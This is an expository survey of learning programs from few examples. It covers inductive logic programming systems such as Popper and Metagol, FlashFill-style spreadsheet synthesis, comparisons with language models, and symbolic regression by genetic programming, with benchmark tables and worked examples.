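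The ILP systems of the 1990s rarely learned recursive programs from a few examples because most of them, including Progol, built a theory one rule at a time, starting from one example. Suppose the example is that the last element of [3, 1, 7] is 7. The recursive rule explains this only if another example or a previously learned rule establishes that the last element of [1, 7] is 7. Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton note in *Turning 30* (2020) that these systems need examples of both the simplest case and the recursive case, in that order. A user who understands the method can supply them, but a random collection of lists will seldom include both a list and its tail.

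### Learning from failures

Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, avoid this problem by testing whole programs, so the two rules are accepted or rejected together. Their system, Popper, is named after Karl Popper, for his idea of falsification. It repeats three stages. First, a constraint solver generates a program that satisfies all the constraints so far, trying smaller programs first. Prolog then tests the program on the examples. If the program fails, Popper turns the failure into new constraints, which rule out other programs without running them.

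Cropper and Morel illustrate this with "last" and a program space small enough to list. The background relations are head, tail, empty and reverse. The positive examples are that "laura" ends in a and "penelope" ends in e. The negative examples are the false statements that "emma" ends in m and "james" ends in e.

Popper first tries the rule "B is the head of A", which returns the first letter. This rule is too specific because it gets neither positive example right. Adding conditions cannot help, so Popper removes every program that consists of this rule with extra conditions.

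Popper next tries "B is the head of the tail of A", which returns the second letter. By coincidence, this fits both "laura" and "penelope". But it also accepts the false statement about "emma", so it is too general, and Popper removes every program that combines this rule with others. Without negative examples, the search would have ended here with the wrong program.

The third attempt reverses the list and takes the head. It fits all four examples, so Popper returns it. This program is not recursive, because Popper was given the relation "reverse", which Cropper and Morel left out of their main experiments.

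The pruning is safe because, without negation, adding a condition to a rule can never make the rule cover more, and adding a rule to a program can never make the program cover less. So if a program accepts a false statement, all its generalisations accept it too, and if it misses a true statement, all its specialisations also miss it.

To apply this, Popper needs a way to recognise generalisations from their text. A rule C₁ *subsumes* a rule C₂ if some substitution θ for the variables of C₁ turns all its literals into literals of C₂:

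C₁θ ⊆ C₂

A program H₁ is a generalisation of H₂ if, for every rule in H₂, some rule in H₁ subsumes it. In that case H₁ logically implies H₂, so anything that follows from H₂ also follows from H₁. But H₁ can imply H₂ without meeting this condition, so this textual test misses some programs that Popper could safely remove. Popper can't test for implication itself, because no algorithm can decide in general whether one rule implies another.

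Popper has a third kind of constraint for programs that cover no positive examples. Such a program cannot be part of the shortest non-recursive solution, because deleting it would leave a shorter solution. This argument does not hold for recursive programs. The first rule for "last" covers only one-element lists, so it covers neither "alan" nor "turing", yet the recursive program cannot work without it. Popper therefore restricts this constraint to non-recursive programs.

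None of the three constraints removes a shortest solution. Because Popper tries shorter programs first, it is certain to return a shortest program that fits the examples, if the search space contains one and every candidate eventually stops. Some recursive candidates run forever, so in the list experiments Popper stopped any test still running after a tenth of a second and counted it as a failure.

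Short rules that fail are especially useful. *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) gives the example of the rule "B is A without its last element if A is empty". Popper would never propose this rule, because nothing in it determines B, but its failure rules out many longer rules that contain it. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) describes how to remove pointless rules before the search begins. For example, a rule that requires a number to be both even and odd can never apply, whatever the examples are.

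### Templates and invented relations

Meta-interpretive learning, an earlier approach to recursion, restricts the form of the rules. The user supplies templates called *metarules*, in which even the names of the relations are variables. One template chains two relations together:

P(A, B) ← Q(A, C), R(C, B)

Another is recursive:

P(A, B) ← Q(A, C), P(C, B)

Metagol, the best-known system of this kind, looks for relations to replace P, Q and R. Replacing P with "last" and Q with "tail" in the recursive template gives the recursive rule for "last". It is hard to know which templates to supply. Too few may exclude the right program, and Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton write that there is little work on how to choose them.

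The templates also make *predicate invention* easier, which means defining new relations that nobody supplied. To drop the first four elements of a list, for example, Metagol can define a relation that drops two elements by chaining "tail" with itself, and then chain that new relation with itself. Each further rule doubles the number of elements dropped, so ten rules are enough to drop 1,024. Most earlier systems could not invent relations, partly because it was unclear how many arguments a new relation should have. A template fixes the number of arguments in advance. The original Popper could not invent relations, but later versions can.

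### How many examples, and how long a program

Cropper and Morel tested Popper on ten list programs, eight of them recursive. They compared it with Metagol, with Aleph, an older system that builds one rule at a time as Progol does, and with a version of Popper that learned nothing from its failures. Each task had ten positive and ten negative examples, using random lists of up to 50 numbers, and each system had five minutes. This table gives the running time and the accuracy on new examples for seven of the tasks. Half of the new examples were negative, so an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

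| Task | Popper | Popper without learned constraints | Metagol | Aleph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three elements equal (not recursive) | 99%, 0.2 s | 99%, 0.4 s | 99%, 0.9 s | 99%, 0.5 s |
| Membership of a list | 100%, 0.4 s | 100%, 7 s | 100%, 0.3 s | 50%, 0.9 s |
| Last element | 100%, 2 s | 50%, 300 s | 100%, 0.7 s | 50%, 1 s |
| All elements even | 100%, 4 s | 100%, 159 s | 50%, 300 s | 50%, 1 s |
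| Length | 100%, 12 s | 50%, 300 s | 50%, 300 s | 50%, 1 s |
| Sorted or not | 100%, 23 s | 50%, 300 s | 50%, 300 s | 68%, 0.8 s |
| Duplicate elements | 98%, 36 s | 50%, 300 s | 100%, 2 s | 50%, 1 s |

Popper needed the learned constraints to solve six of the ten tasks. For "last", it could use nine background relations and "last" itself, with up to five variables and five conditions in each of two rules. That allows about 600 million ways to write the conditions of one rule, and about 190 quadrillion pairs of rules, although many of these are duplicates or break the restrictions on types. Popper found the right pair in two seconds.

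The comparison with Metagol is less clear, because Metagol was faster on three of the recursive tasks and its results depend on the metarules. Cropper and Morel had to replace one metarule and withhold a background relation to keep Metagol from running forever. They warn against treating the results as a ranking of systems.

Twenty random examples were enough here, but the experiments do not show how quickly accuracy falls with fewer. Cropper and Morel varied the number of examples only from the thousands upwards. In that range, Popper stayed accurate and its running time grew linearly, because additional examples only make each test longer.

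One experiment measured how running time depends on the length of the program, using a simple game in which a player wins by pressing certain buttons. The learner sees 200 winners and 200 losers and must find a single rule that lists the necessary buttons. With 20 buttons, the version of Popper without learned constraints could find rules with up to three conditions within a minute. With 200 buttons, it could find only rules with one condition. Popper itself found rules with ten conditions in both cases, although there are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose ten buttons from 200.

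The additional 180 buttons are irrelevant background knowledge, so this experiment also measures how much irrelevant relations slow the search. Popper took eight seconds to find three buttons among 200 and one second to find four among 20. Metagol took 57 seconds on the first task and 50 on the second, and did not find larger numbers of buttons in either setting.

This kind of irrelevance is easy to handle, however. If even one winner did not press button 7, the rule "press button 7" fails, and Popper removes every one-rule program that mentions that button. About 200 tests therefore discard nearly all the irrelevant buttons, and the ten that remain have only 1,023 combinations. When the answer may need several rules, Popper has to keep a rule that fits some of the positive examples, because it could be part of a larger program. Cropper and Morel saw this in a task where a robot has to reach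 the top row of a grid. On small grids, "move up twice" was right for some starting positions, so Popper could not rule it out completely, and learning took slightly longer than on large grids.

Irrelevant knowledge also builds up when a system reuses what it has learned. Cropper and colleagues describe a version of Metagol that solves easy tasks first and adds the solutions to its background knowledge. This works much better than learning each task separately, but the accumulated programs eventually hamper the search. A successor, Forgetgol, deletes some of them, which shrinks the program space and reduces the number of examples it needs.

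### Rules about positions instead of whole lists

A short program can also cover long inputs without recursion. *Relational Decomposition for Program Synthesis* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2024) breaks each example into facts about single positions. One task is to insert the letter "a" at position 2, so that "lion" becomes "laion". The input becomes four facts, such as "position 1 holds l", and the output becomes five. Popper then learns three rules: positions before 2 keep their letter, position 2 holds "a", and every later position takes the input letter from one place to its left.

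These rules work for words of any length without recursion, and they grow more slowly than ordinary programs. A program that processes the whole list needs at least eight steps to insert a letter at position 3, but the same task still takes only three rules of at most three literals each. Popper can learn the three rules separately and then combine them. Each example also provides more training data, because every output position becomes a positive example and every other possible value there becomes a negative one.

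On 250 list tasks, with an hour allowed for each, the new representation raised Popper's accuracy from 14% to 52%. HL, a system designed to imitate human learning on these tasks, scored 35%. HL had beaten two gradient-trained models, Codex and RobustFill, and RobustFill had needed three days of training. One of the tasks is to reverse a list and put its length at both ends. Fewer than a quarter of people's answers were right and HL scored zero, but Popper learned three rules that gave the right answer every time.

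Hand-made operations still helped where they suited the task. On text tasks from spreadsheet users, the new representation scored 71%, compared with 79% for a representation designed for text. On one-dimensional picture puzzles, it scored 69%, compared with 94% for a system with operations such as "fill" and "mirror". It failed on tasks that require counting. For example, Popper could not learn to colour a picture with its most common colour, because nobody had supplied a way to count and a rule about single positions cannot easily account for the whole picture.

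### Mislabelled examples

The proof that Popper's pruning is safe assumes that every example is labelled correctly. If a user mistakenly enters 1 as the last element of [3, 1, 7], the correct program fails, and Popper discards it along with all its specialisations. The search then finds either a longer program that reproduces the mistake or nothing. The original Popper therefore handled labelling errors less well than Progol, which could accept a rule that covered a few inactive compounds.

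Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette dealt with noise in ILP by training with gradient descent. Their system, differentiable ILP, generates candidate rules from templates and gives each a numerical weight. Facts have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The system applies the weighted rules for several steps, compares the results with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A wrong label then slightly increases the right program's error but does not exclude the program. After training, the rules with the largest weights form a readable program.

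*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) reports tests on 20 tasks about arithmetic, lists, group theory and family trees, all with small training sets. Evans and Grefenstette did not try the mutagenicity data because their system needs too much memory. Small tasks can also be hard for differentiable systems. In *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026), a newer system of this kind had to learn which numbers are divisible by three and which by five, but its rules covered only zero.

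Symbolic systems can tolerate noise by minimising description length. A simple measure of this length is the number of literals in a program plus the number of examples it gets wrong. If the seven-literal program for "last" gets one mislabelled example wrong, its total is 8. Adding a special rule to reproduce the mistake would take at least two more literals and bring the total to at least 9, so the learner keeps the correct program.

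A learner can still prune when examples are noisy, but it can rule out fewer programs. If a program wrongly accepts five negative examples, all its generalisations do too. When programs are scored by errors plus length, with lower scores better, each generalisation therefore scores at least five plus its own length. A learner that already has a solution scoring 8 can discard every such generalisation with three or more literals, but it has to keep the shorter ones. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) adapted Popper to noisy examples, and in 2024 Céline Hocquette and colleagues gave Popper a method based on description length. Cropper and Morel had predicted that handling noise would make learning slower.

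### Geometry problems that defeated the tested systems

The programs in all these experiments have only a few rules. In *GeoILP*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2025) built 835 much larger tasks from plane geometry, along with 207 that require learning several relations at once. They took problems ranging from textbook exercises to regional olympiads and used a deduction program to derive everything that followed from the given facts. The learner is given these facts and the conclusions and has to recover the rules that connect them. One such rule is that if P and Q are each equally far from A and B, then the line PQ is perpendicular to AB.

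In most of the single-relation tasks, the reference solution has between 10 and 100 rules, and the largest has 1,783. Nearly all of these solutions are recursive, often with two relations that depend on each other, and 96% require invented relations. Some relations have eight arguments, such as the one that holds when two angles, each defined by four points, are equal.

Chen and colleagues ran Popper for a day on the easiest level, and it returned nothing. That level makes up 2% of the tasks, and its solutions have at most 20 rules, each with at most two conditions. Difflog, which searches by numerical optimisation, ran out of memory on a machine with 500 gigabytes. Chen and colleagues ruled out several other systems without running them, because those systems cannot represent relations with so many arguments or need hand-made templates for each task.

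Popper failed partly because of the test conditions. Chen and colleagues wanted to know what ILP can do without expert guidance, so they let every rule use up to 12 variables, the most that any task requires. There are about 430 million ways to fill the eight places of a single relation with 12 variables. An expert would have set tighter limits for the easy tasks, and Popper might then have solved some of them. But setting such limits well generally requires knowing something about the answer.

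### Language models on the same tasks

An LLM can propose logical rules without searching the program space systematically. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) replaces Popper's generator with an LLM and keeps Prolog as the tester. The LLM is given the background knowledge and all the examples, and proposes three programs at a time. If none is right, it gets a description of what went wrong, with some of the examples that caused the failure, and tries again. This repeats for up to 20 rounds.

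They tried this on 30 tasks from Popper's own test suite with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Popper and all three LLMs solved every task. The LLMs needed 1.4 to 1.7 rounds on average, so they usually succeeded on the first attempt, but they took 334 to 1,632 seconds per task, compared with 82 for Popper. Popper spent 1,186 seconds, nearly half its total time, on a single puzzle that the LLMs solved in one or two rounds.

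Nine of the tasks come from inductive general game playing, where the learner has to work out a game's rules from records of play. One of these, predicting the next state of a game with buttons, was among the hardest for the LLMs and took up to seven rounds. But tasks from Popper's own suite are poorly suited to finding the limits of either method, and Benterki and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the perfect scores.

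Because the LLMs might have recognised a task from names such as "parent" or "tail", Benterki and colleagues repeated the experiment with meaningless names. The LLMs still solved all 30 tasks, in 1.9 to 2.6 rounds on average, though the game with buttons now took up to 14 rounds. This rules out a simple dependence on names, but the LLMs may still have seen similar programs in training, since standard exercises have a recognisable structure whatever the names are.

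A more serious weakness is that a task counted as solved if the program fitted the given examples, with no test on new ones. One task, a standard analysis of how pointers behave in programs, had no negative examples, and Gemini, Popper and GPT were all counted as solving it. Gemini produced the textbook rules. Popper's solution relied on coincidences in the data and would fail on larger programs. GPT's answer was correct at first, but when the system prompted GPT to simplify it, GPT introduced an error into one of the rules, which the tests did not detect.

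Weaker models seem to benefit more from a symbolic learner. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) used a small Qwen model to classify pictures of simple objects according to a hidden rule. The model was right on 52% of test pictures when it answered directly and on 36% when it wrote the rule itself. When Metagol derived the rule instead, accuracy rose to 82%. This gain depended heavily on the choice of ILP system. Popper reached only 47% in the same role, and ILASP ran out of time.

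## Filling a spreadsheet column from one or two examples

Popper had twenty labelled examples for each list task, but someone who wants to turn a spreadsheet column of full names into initials will type only one or two. If the software needs many more than that, it is quicker to do the whole column by hand. With FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, the user types the first result or two. FlashFill then finds a program that produces those results and runs it on the remaining rows.

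Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft Research designed FlashFill after studying Excel help forums, where people mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes a thread in which a user wanted to extract codes such as 865-000-0000 from longer lines. An expert suggested taking the 12 characters after the first "]", which failed on a line with no bracket, and then working outwards from the first hyphen, which failed on a line containing the name GEDA-MARY. The third suggestion, to look for the pattern ???-???-????, where each question mark stands for any character, worked on the whole sheet. A stricter pattern that allowed only digits would also have worked, because the program only has to be right on the rows the user has.

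Such exchanges could take days, and Gulwani wanted software to take the expert's place and answer in seconds. According to Le, Raza and colleagues (2017) in *Interactive Program Synthesis*, users will go through several rounds of corrections but become frustrated if a round takes more than one or two seconds. Most users cannot program, so they judge the result by looking at the filled cells.

### The language of pieces

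A FlashFill program builds its output by joining pieces, each either fixed text or a substring of the input. It specifies where a substring starts and ends by counting characters from either end of the input or by describing what is next to the position, such as "just before the first number". One forum user wanted to extract the quantity from grocery lines like "CAMP DRY DBL NDL 3.6 OZ". A program that takes everything from just before the first number to the end of the line returns "3.6 OZ" here and "1 PK" for "CHORE BOY HD SC SPNG 1 PK".

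The DSL also has loops and conditions. A loop can repeat a piece, so that "take every capital letter" turns "International Business Machines" into "IBM". A condition can choose between ways of joining pieces, for instance one for dates with slashes and another for dates with dots. Gulwani left out arithmetic and allowed only simple text patterns so that the system could list every way of describing a given position.

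### Storing all the programs that fit

FlashFill finds all the programs that fit the examples, rather than stopping at the first. *FlashMeta* (Polozov and Gulwani, 2015) mentions up to 10³⁰ such programs for a typical practical language.

Suppose the output is the phone number "(323) 708-7700", which has 14 characters. There are 8,192 ways to cut it into pieces, but the pieces always come from the same 105 substrings. FlashFill therefore draws a graph with a point before the first character and one after every character, and an arrow from each point to every later one. Each arrow stands for one substring and has a list of the ways to produce it. Any route from the first point to the last is a way of cutting up the output, and choosing one entry from each arrow's list along the route gives a complete program. If every list had five entries, the graph would hold 525 entries and represent 5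 × 6¹³ programs, or about 65 billion.

Structures of this kind are called *version space algebras*. They combine sets of programs in two ways. A union contains every program in either set, so the sizes add up, apart from overlaps. A join connects any program from one set to any program from the other with an operator such as concatenation, so the sizes multiply. A join stores only the two sets, not every combination, so the number of programs can grow much faster than the storage they need.

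When the user gives a second example, FlashFill builds a second graph and keeps only the programs that occur in both, without listing them. Each point in the combined graph is a pair of points, one from each output, and each arrow keeps only the entries that appear on both original arrows. The time this takes depends on the sizes of the two graphs, not on how many programs they represent.

### From full names to initials

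A toy version of the language has few enough programs to count. Each piece of the output is either fixed text or a single character from the input. The program can pick that character by counting either characters or capitals, from the left or the right.

The user first gives Ada Lovelace → AL. The A could be fixed text, the first character, the twelfth character from the end, the first capital or the second-last capital. The L could be fixed text, the fifth character, the eighth from the end, the second capital or the last capital. This gives 5 × 5 = 25 programs with two pieces, plus one that prints "AL" as a single piece of fixed text.

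| Examples so far | Ways to get the first initial | Ways to get the second | Programs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace → AL | 5 | 5 | 26 |
| and Alan Turing → AT | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| and Grace Brewster Hopper → GH | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The second example removes most of the programs that count characters, because the two names differ in length. It leaves the fixed "A", since both people have that initial. The third example removes the fixed "A", along with "second capital" and "second-last capital", both of which would pick the B of Brewster. The two remaining programs differ only in whether they take the first character or the first capital as the first initial, which matters if somebody has typed a space before a name.

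Three examples are too many for most users, so FlashFill ranks the programs and runs the best one after the first example. Gulwani's ranking prefers fewer pieces, text copied from the input to fixed text, and positions described by the surrounding text to positions found by counting characters. He admits that some of these choices are subjective. In the toy language, the last two preferences cut the 26 programs left after the Ada Lovelace example to four. All four turn Alan Turing into AT, so the user doesn't need to give that example. But each gives a different result for Grace Brewster Hopper (GB, GH, BB or BH), so the output for that row depends on which program ranks first, unless the user supplies the right answer.

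Both of the final programs turn Ronald McDonald into RD. If the user corrects this to RM, no program is left, because the toy language cannot express "the capital after the last space", although the real language can. When no single way of joining pieces fits all the examples, FlashFill can also sort the examples into as few groups as it can, find a program for each group, and look for a condition that tells the groups apart.

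### How many tasks, and how fast

Gulwani tested a prototype on more than 100 problems from the forums and the Excel team. It took less than a tenth of a second on average. When the user started with one example of each input format, which usually meant one to three examples, the first answer was typically right. No problem took more than four rounds of correction, and Gulwani found no case where the language could express a solution but the system failed to learn it.

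A later paper, *FlashFill++* (Cambronero, Gulwani and colleagues, 2023), compared four systems on 886 public tasks: a reimplementation of FlashFill, the paper's own successor to it, a research system called Duet, and SmartFill, the neural feature in Google Sheets. Each system started with one example, and whenever its program got a row wrong, it received that row as another example.

| System | Tasks solved | Average examples | Average time |
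|---|---|---|---|
| FlashFill | 575 of 886 | 1.4 | 1.1 s |
| FlashFill++ | 819 of 886 | 1.5 | 0.2 s |
| Duet | 479 of 886 | 2.0 | 0.8 s |
| SmartFill | 89 of 781 | 2.8 | not measured |

The averages cover only the tasks that each system solved. They also assume a user who notices every mistake, so they measure how many examples each system needs rather than how many a real user would give before stopping. The score may understate SmartFill's performance, because Cambronero and colleagues could access it only through the browser.

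### Making such systems cheaper to build

Gulwani spent a year building a robust prototype of FlashFill, and the Excel team needed six more months to turn it into a product. The search algorithm was tied to FlashFill's domain-specific language, so even a small change to the language could mean rewriting the search.

Polozov and Gulwani separated the two in a framework called FlashMeta. For each operator, the designer writes a *witness function*, which works backwards from the operator's output to its possible inputs. If joining two pieces gave "(323) 708-7700", the first piece must be one of 13 beginnings of that text. If the first piece was "(323) ", the second must be "708-7700". A general algorithm applies these functions until it reaches fixed text or a position in the input. It saves the answer to each subproblem, which produces FlashFill's graph without anyone programming it.

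Rebuilding FlashFill with FlashMeta took one month and 3,000 lines of code, compared with 12,000 lines in the original. Some Microsoft product engineers with no experience of program synthesis also built tools with FlashMeta. One extension lets a substring's end depend on its start, as in "ten characters after the first digit". Adding it took a few minutes in the new system, and Polozov and Gulwani estimate that it would have taken a couple of weeks in the old one.

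The method needs operators with few possible inputs for each output. Polozov and Gulwani give the bitwise "or" of two 32-bit numbers as a counterexample. If the result is all 1s, there are 3³² pairs of inputs to consider, nearly two quadrillion.

Dates and numbers cause the same trouble, and the Excel team reported that support for them was among the features users asked for most. A system working backwards from "Fri" would have to consider every Friday in the calendar. FlashFill++ handles this with *cuts*, which are functions written by the designer that use the input as well as the output to propose only plausible intermediate values, such as the dates that occur in the text. It can then learn from one example how to turn an emergency-call record containing "2015-12-11 @ 13:34:52" into "Fri, 12PM - 3PM".

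FlashFill++ has over 40 operators, while the original FlashFill had three that worked directly on text. A larger language also contains more strange programs that happen to fit the examples. The designer therefore sets an order of precedence, and the search tries less favoured operators only when the favoured ones fail. Without precedence, the average time rose from 0.23 to 0.36 seconds and the average number of examples from 1.53 to 1.59, so precedence mainly improves speed. Cuts and precedence both depend on the designer's judgement, and a badly chosen cut can exclude the right program.

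The larger language also makes the programs easier to read. FlashFill++ can express "the first four characters" directly where FlashFill needed a long pattern, and the Python code it generates is 76% shorter on average. This helps users who can program and want to check what they are running.

### When the filled column is wrong

A system with no knowledge of dates can learn from the single example nov → November to add "ember", and it then turns "jan" into "Janember". That mistake is easy to see, but John Walkenbach, an author of Excel textbooks quoted by Le and colleagues, expected many users to glance at a few filled cells and assume that the rest were right. He advised users to "be very careful." Le and colleagues agree that checking by eye becomes cumbersome or impossible in a large sheet.

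Gulwani's prototype highlighted cells for which the programs that fit the examples gave different answers, to draw the user's attention to them. The system of Le and colleagues also asks the user questions chosen to distinguish between the remaining programs. Neither method helps if no program in the language computes the right answer.

A wrong program can also produce the right output by luck. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted to copy the page-view counts for web addresses in a "pictures" folder and put 0 for the rest. The language had no test for the word "pictures", so the system's program checked for six slashes, which only those addresses contained. The column was correct, but the program would have failed once someone added a folder that changed the number of slashes.

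Mistyped examples and ambiguous inputs can both mislead the search. If the user mistypes an example, such as "Kimberley, J." for Kimberly Jones, no simple program fits all the examples. Gulwani's prototype puts the odd example in its own group, fails to find a condition that distinguishes it, and prompts the user to check for a typing error. This works only when there are enough correct examples to outweigh the wrong one. Inputs can also be ambiguous, since 2/3/2020 means 2 March to some people and 3 February to others. *Transforming Spreadsheet Data Types Using Examples* (Singh and Gulwani, 2016) applies a probabilistic approach, which allows for noisy examples, to cleaning dates, times, names and units.

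Some tasks need facts that are not in the sheet. Given France → Paris, the simplest program in FlashFill's language prints "Paris" on every row. A designer can add a table of capitals, but then needs more tables for dialling codes, currencies and everything else users might want. Cambronero and colleagues mention a 2021 system that instead combined FlashFill with the language model GPT-3, which could supply the state for a city such as San Francisco.

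### Putting the examples in a prompt

An LLM's training data contains many such facts. The simplest way to use the model is to write the example pairs into its prompt, add a new input, and let it continue the text. In this method, called in-context learning, the model's parameters stay the same, and the examples affect only what it predicts next. It needs no DSL and no search, but the model predicts each row separately and can get any of them wrong, whereas a program applies the same rule to every row. Slides by Gulwani (2023) show such errors in tables of the opening letters of month names. GPT-3 wrote "Sep" for September where the first four letters were needed, and GPT-4 wrote "Septem" where the first five were needed.

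The other way is to have the LLM write a program from the examples, and to reject the program if it gets any of them wrong. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) was the first careful test of this. Existing models did poorly when simply prompted, so Li and Ellis trained one further on this task. They started from 40 text-editing problems, had an LLM invent about 10,000 similar programs and inputs, and ran the programs to get the outputs. They then trained the model to predict each program from its input-output pairs.

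On 100 text tasks from Microsoft's PROSE collection, the largest of these models, with 33 billion parameters, solved 82%. FlashFill, as built into Excel for Mac, solved 33%. FlashFill++ had found a correct program for nearly 100%, but that figure includes tasks for which it also found wrong programs that fitted the examples. By the same generous measure, the LLM scored 88%. Each task came with ten examples, or as many as the collection had, so these scores do not measure how well the model does with one or two.

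The LLM could write programs outside any text-editing DSL. Given NY → New York and two similar pairs, it wrote a table of states that included some not in the examples. But it almost never got a program right on the first attempt. It needed tens or hundreds of attempts, which took a few minutes per problem on a graphics processor. Its accuracy also depended on the problems it was trained on. A smaller version scored 76% after training on problems like those in the test and 59% after training on an easier collection.

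Li and Ellis also studied what makes a task hard for such a model. When a search tries short programs first, tasks that need longer programs are harder. For the LLM, program length predicted difficulty poorly, and the best predictor was the probability the model assigned to the correct program given the examples. Explaining why it assigns a high probability to some programs and a low one to others is much harder than explaining why FlashFill fails on a task.

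The older method is more practical in a product because it is faster and needs less computing power. FlashFill++ takes about a quarter of a second on a machine with two processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, while Li and Ellis concede that a model the size of theirs is impractical on most users' computers. According to Gulwani's slides, FlashFill++ was available by 2023 in Microsoft Power Apps, Power Automate and the online version of Excel.

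General-purpose LLMs have since become good at these tasks without special training. *PBE Meets LLM* (Zhang and Park, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on text tasks and on tasks that rearrange whole tables. The scores give partial credit for each correct cell. On the PROSE text tasks, GPT-4o scored 76% with one attempt and 87% when it retried after a second copy pointed out its errors. Microsoft's PROSE system scored 95% on these tasks, but only 14% to 29% on the four collections of table tasks, where GPT-4o with retries scored 79% to 94%. Foofah, a search system designed for tables, scored only 30% on the text tasks.

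Running Foofah first and calling GPT-4o only when Foofah failed gave the best overall score, 86%. This was less than two points above GPT-4o with retries. Such small gaps mean little here because one of the paper's averages is lower than all five scores it is supposed to summarise.

GPT-4o's errors resembled FlashFill's. In one task, the example rows happened to contain the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and GPT-4o's program used them as positions in a list. It crashed on rows numbered 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. Another program, meant to extract the years in which authors died, read "2-Dec-65" as 2065. The models of late 2026 are much stronger and probably make fewer mistakes like the second, which come from not applying common knowledge. Mistakes like the first are harder to prevent because the examples fit both the intended program and the wrong one.

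More information from the user can settle such cases, and researchers have recently tried to ask for it efficiently. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (November 2026) uses an LLM as a source of probabilities over Python programs.

The paper's algorithm updates these probabilities as examples arrive and chooses which input to ask about next. On CodeARC, a benchmark in which the learner must recover a hidden program by requesting its outputs, most of the models tested were more accurate with this algorithm than when the LLM chose its own questions. Accuracy improved by up to 22 percentage points, with up to 10.5 fewer examples. Gulwani's highlighted cells served the same purpose in 2011, but they could only distinguish between programs in a language he had designed by hand.

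## Finding equations in small tables of measurements

*Symbolic regression* is the search for a formula that fits numerical data. Ordinary regression starts from a form that somebody has chosen, such as a straight line, and calculates the coefficients, while symbolic regression looks for the form as well. Each example is one row of a table, with some input values and the measured output. A FlashFill program can match its examples exactly, but every measurement contains some error, so even the correct formula misses most rows slightly. The learner therefore has to decide how large a miss to accept.

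Scientists found equations in tables of measurements by hand long before computers. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, gives the example of Johannes Kepler, who searched thirty years of Tycho Brahe's observations for patterns. Kepler found that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of the radius of its orbit. Most programs that automate this work use genetic programming.

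### Breeding formulas

Genetic programming stores a formula as a tree, with variables and constants at the tips of the branches and an operation at every joint. The tree for 6 × (t × t) has a multiplication at the top, with a 6 on one side and a second multiplication, which joins two t's, on the other. Each operation, variable and constant is a node, so this tree has five nodes. The number of nodes is the usual measure of a formula's size. Every branch is itself a complete formula, so a program can replace one branch with another and the result will still be a formula.

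The user supplies the primitives and a measure of error. The algorithm then goes through these steps:

1. Create a population of random trees.
2. Calculate each tree's error on the table. A tree with a lower error has a higher *fitness*.
3. Select parents. In a tournament, the program draws a few trees at random and takes the fittest. (An alternative, lexicase selection, looks at the rows one at a time.)
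4. Make children. *Crossover* exchanges a random branch of one parent for a random branch of another. *Mutation* makes a random change to one parent, such as replacing a branch or an operation.
5. Replace the old population with the children, usually keeping the best old tree, and return to step 2.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard version of genetic programming with 200 trees and 100 generations, so one run tests about 20,000 formulas.

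A population of four formulas is enough to show the steps. Suppose a dropped ball has fallen 4.9, 19.6, 44.1 and 78.4 metres after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. The law behind these measurements is 4.9 × t², where t is the time in seconds. The primitives are addition, subtraction, multiplication, t and whole numbers below ten. The table gives each formula's total error over the four measurements, in metres.

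| First population | Error | After one generation | Error | After two generations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × t | 89.2 | 6 × (t × t) | 33.0 | 6 × (t × t) − t | 23.0 |
| t × t | 117.0 | 6 × t | 89.2 | 6 × (t × t) | 33.0 |
| t + 3 | 125.0 | 6 + t | 117.2 | t × (t × t) | 47.0 |
| 8 − t | 129.2 | t | 137.0 | 6 × 6 | 98.0 |

In the first generation, 6 × t and t × t win their tournaments. Crossover swaps the t in the first formula with the whole of the second, producing 6 × (t × t) and t. Mutation changes the × in a copy of 6 × t to +, and the old best formula, 6 × t, survives unchanged. In the second generation, crossover swaps the 6 in 6 × (t × t) with the t in 6 × t, producing t × (t × t) and 6 × 6. Mutation adds "− t" to a copy of the best formula.

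The right form, a constant times t², appears after one generation because crossover combined two formulas that were each half right. But after the second generation, a formula with the wrong form scores best because its "− t" partly offsets a constant that is too large. Mutation could change the 6 to a 5, but 4.9 is not among the primitives.

Modern systems avoid this problem by fitting the constants separately, so the search only has to find the formula's shape. They treat the numbers in each tree as adjustable and use an ordinary numerical method to find the best values. The 6 becomes 4.9 and the error falls to zero. Linear scaling, a version that needs less computation, multiplies a formula's output by the best factor and adds the best offset before measuring the error. It would have given t × t a perfect fit in the first random population.

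The "− t" also illustrates how formulas grow. Trees pick up parts that compensate for faults elsewhere, and parts that do nothing. In 6 × (t × t) + (t − t) × (t + 3), everything after the first plus sign equals zero. Such padding can help a formula's descendants survive, because most changes make a good formula worse, but a change inside t + 3 leaves the child as fit as its parent. Padded trees therefore have more undamaged children, and the population's trees get longer without getting more accurate. This growth of useless code, known as *bloat*, slows down every test and makes the result hard to read.

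A common remedy is to add a penalty for each node. With a penalty of 6 metres per node, 6 × (t × t) scores 33 + 30 = 63 and the seven-node formula with the "− t" scores 23 + 42 = 65, so the formula with the right shape has the lower, better score.

### From BACON to PySR

Programs that look for physical laws are older than genetic programming. Around 1980, BACON found several simple laws in idealised data by applying hand-written rules of thumb. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) credits early forms of genetic programming to two works of 1985 and 1986, but it was John Koza who showed that evolving trees could find formulas. His method made fewer assumptions about the formula's form.

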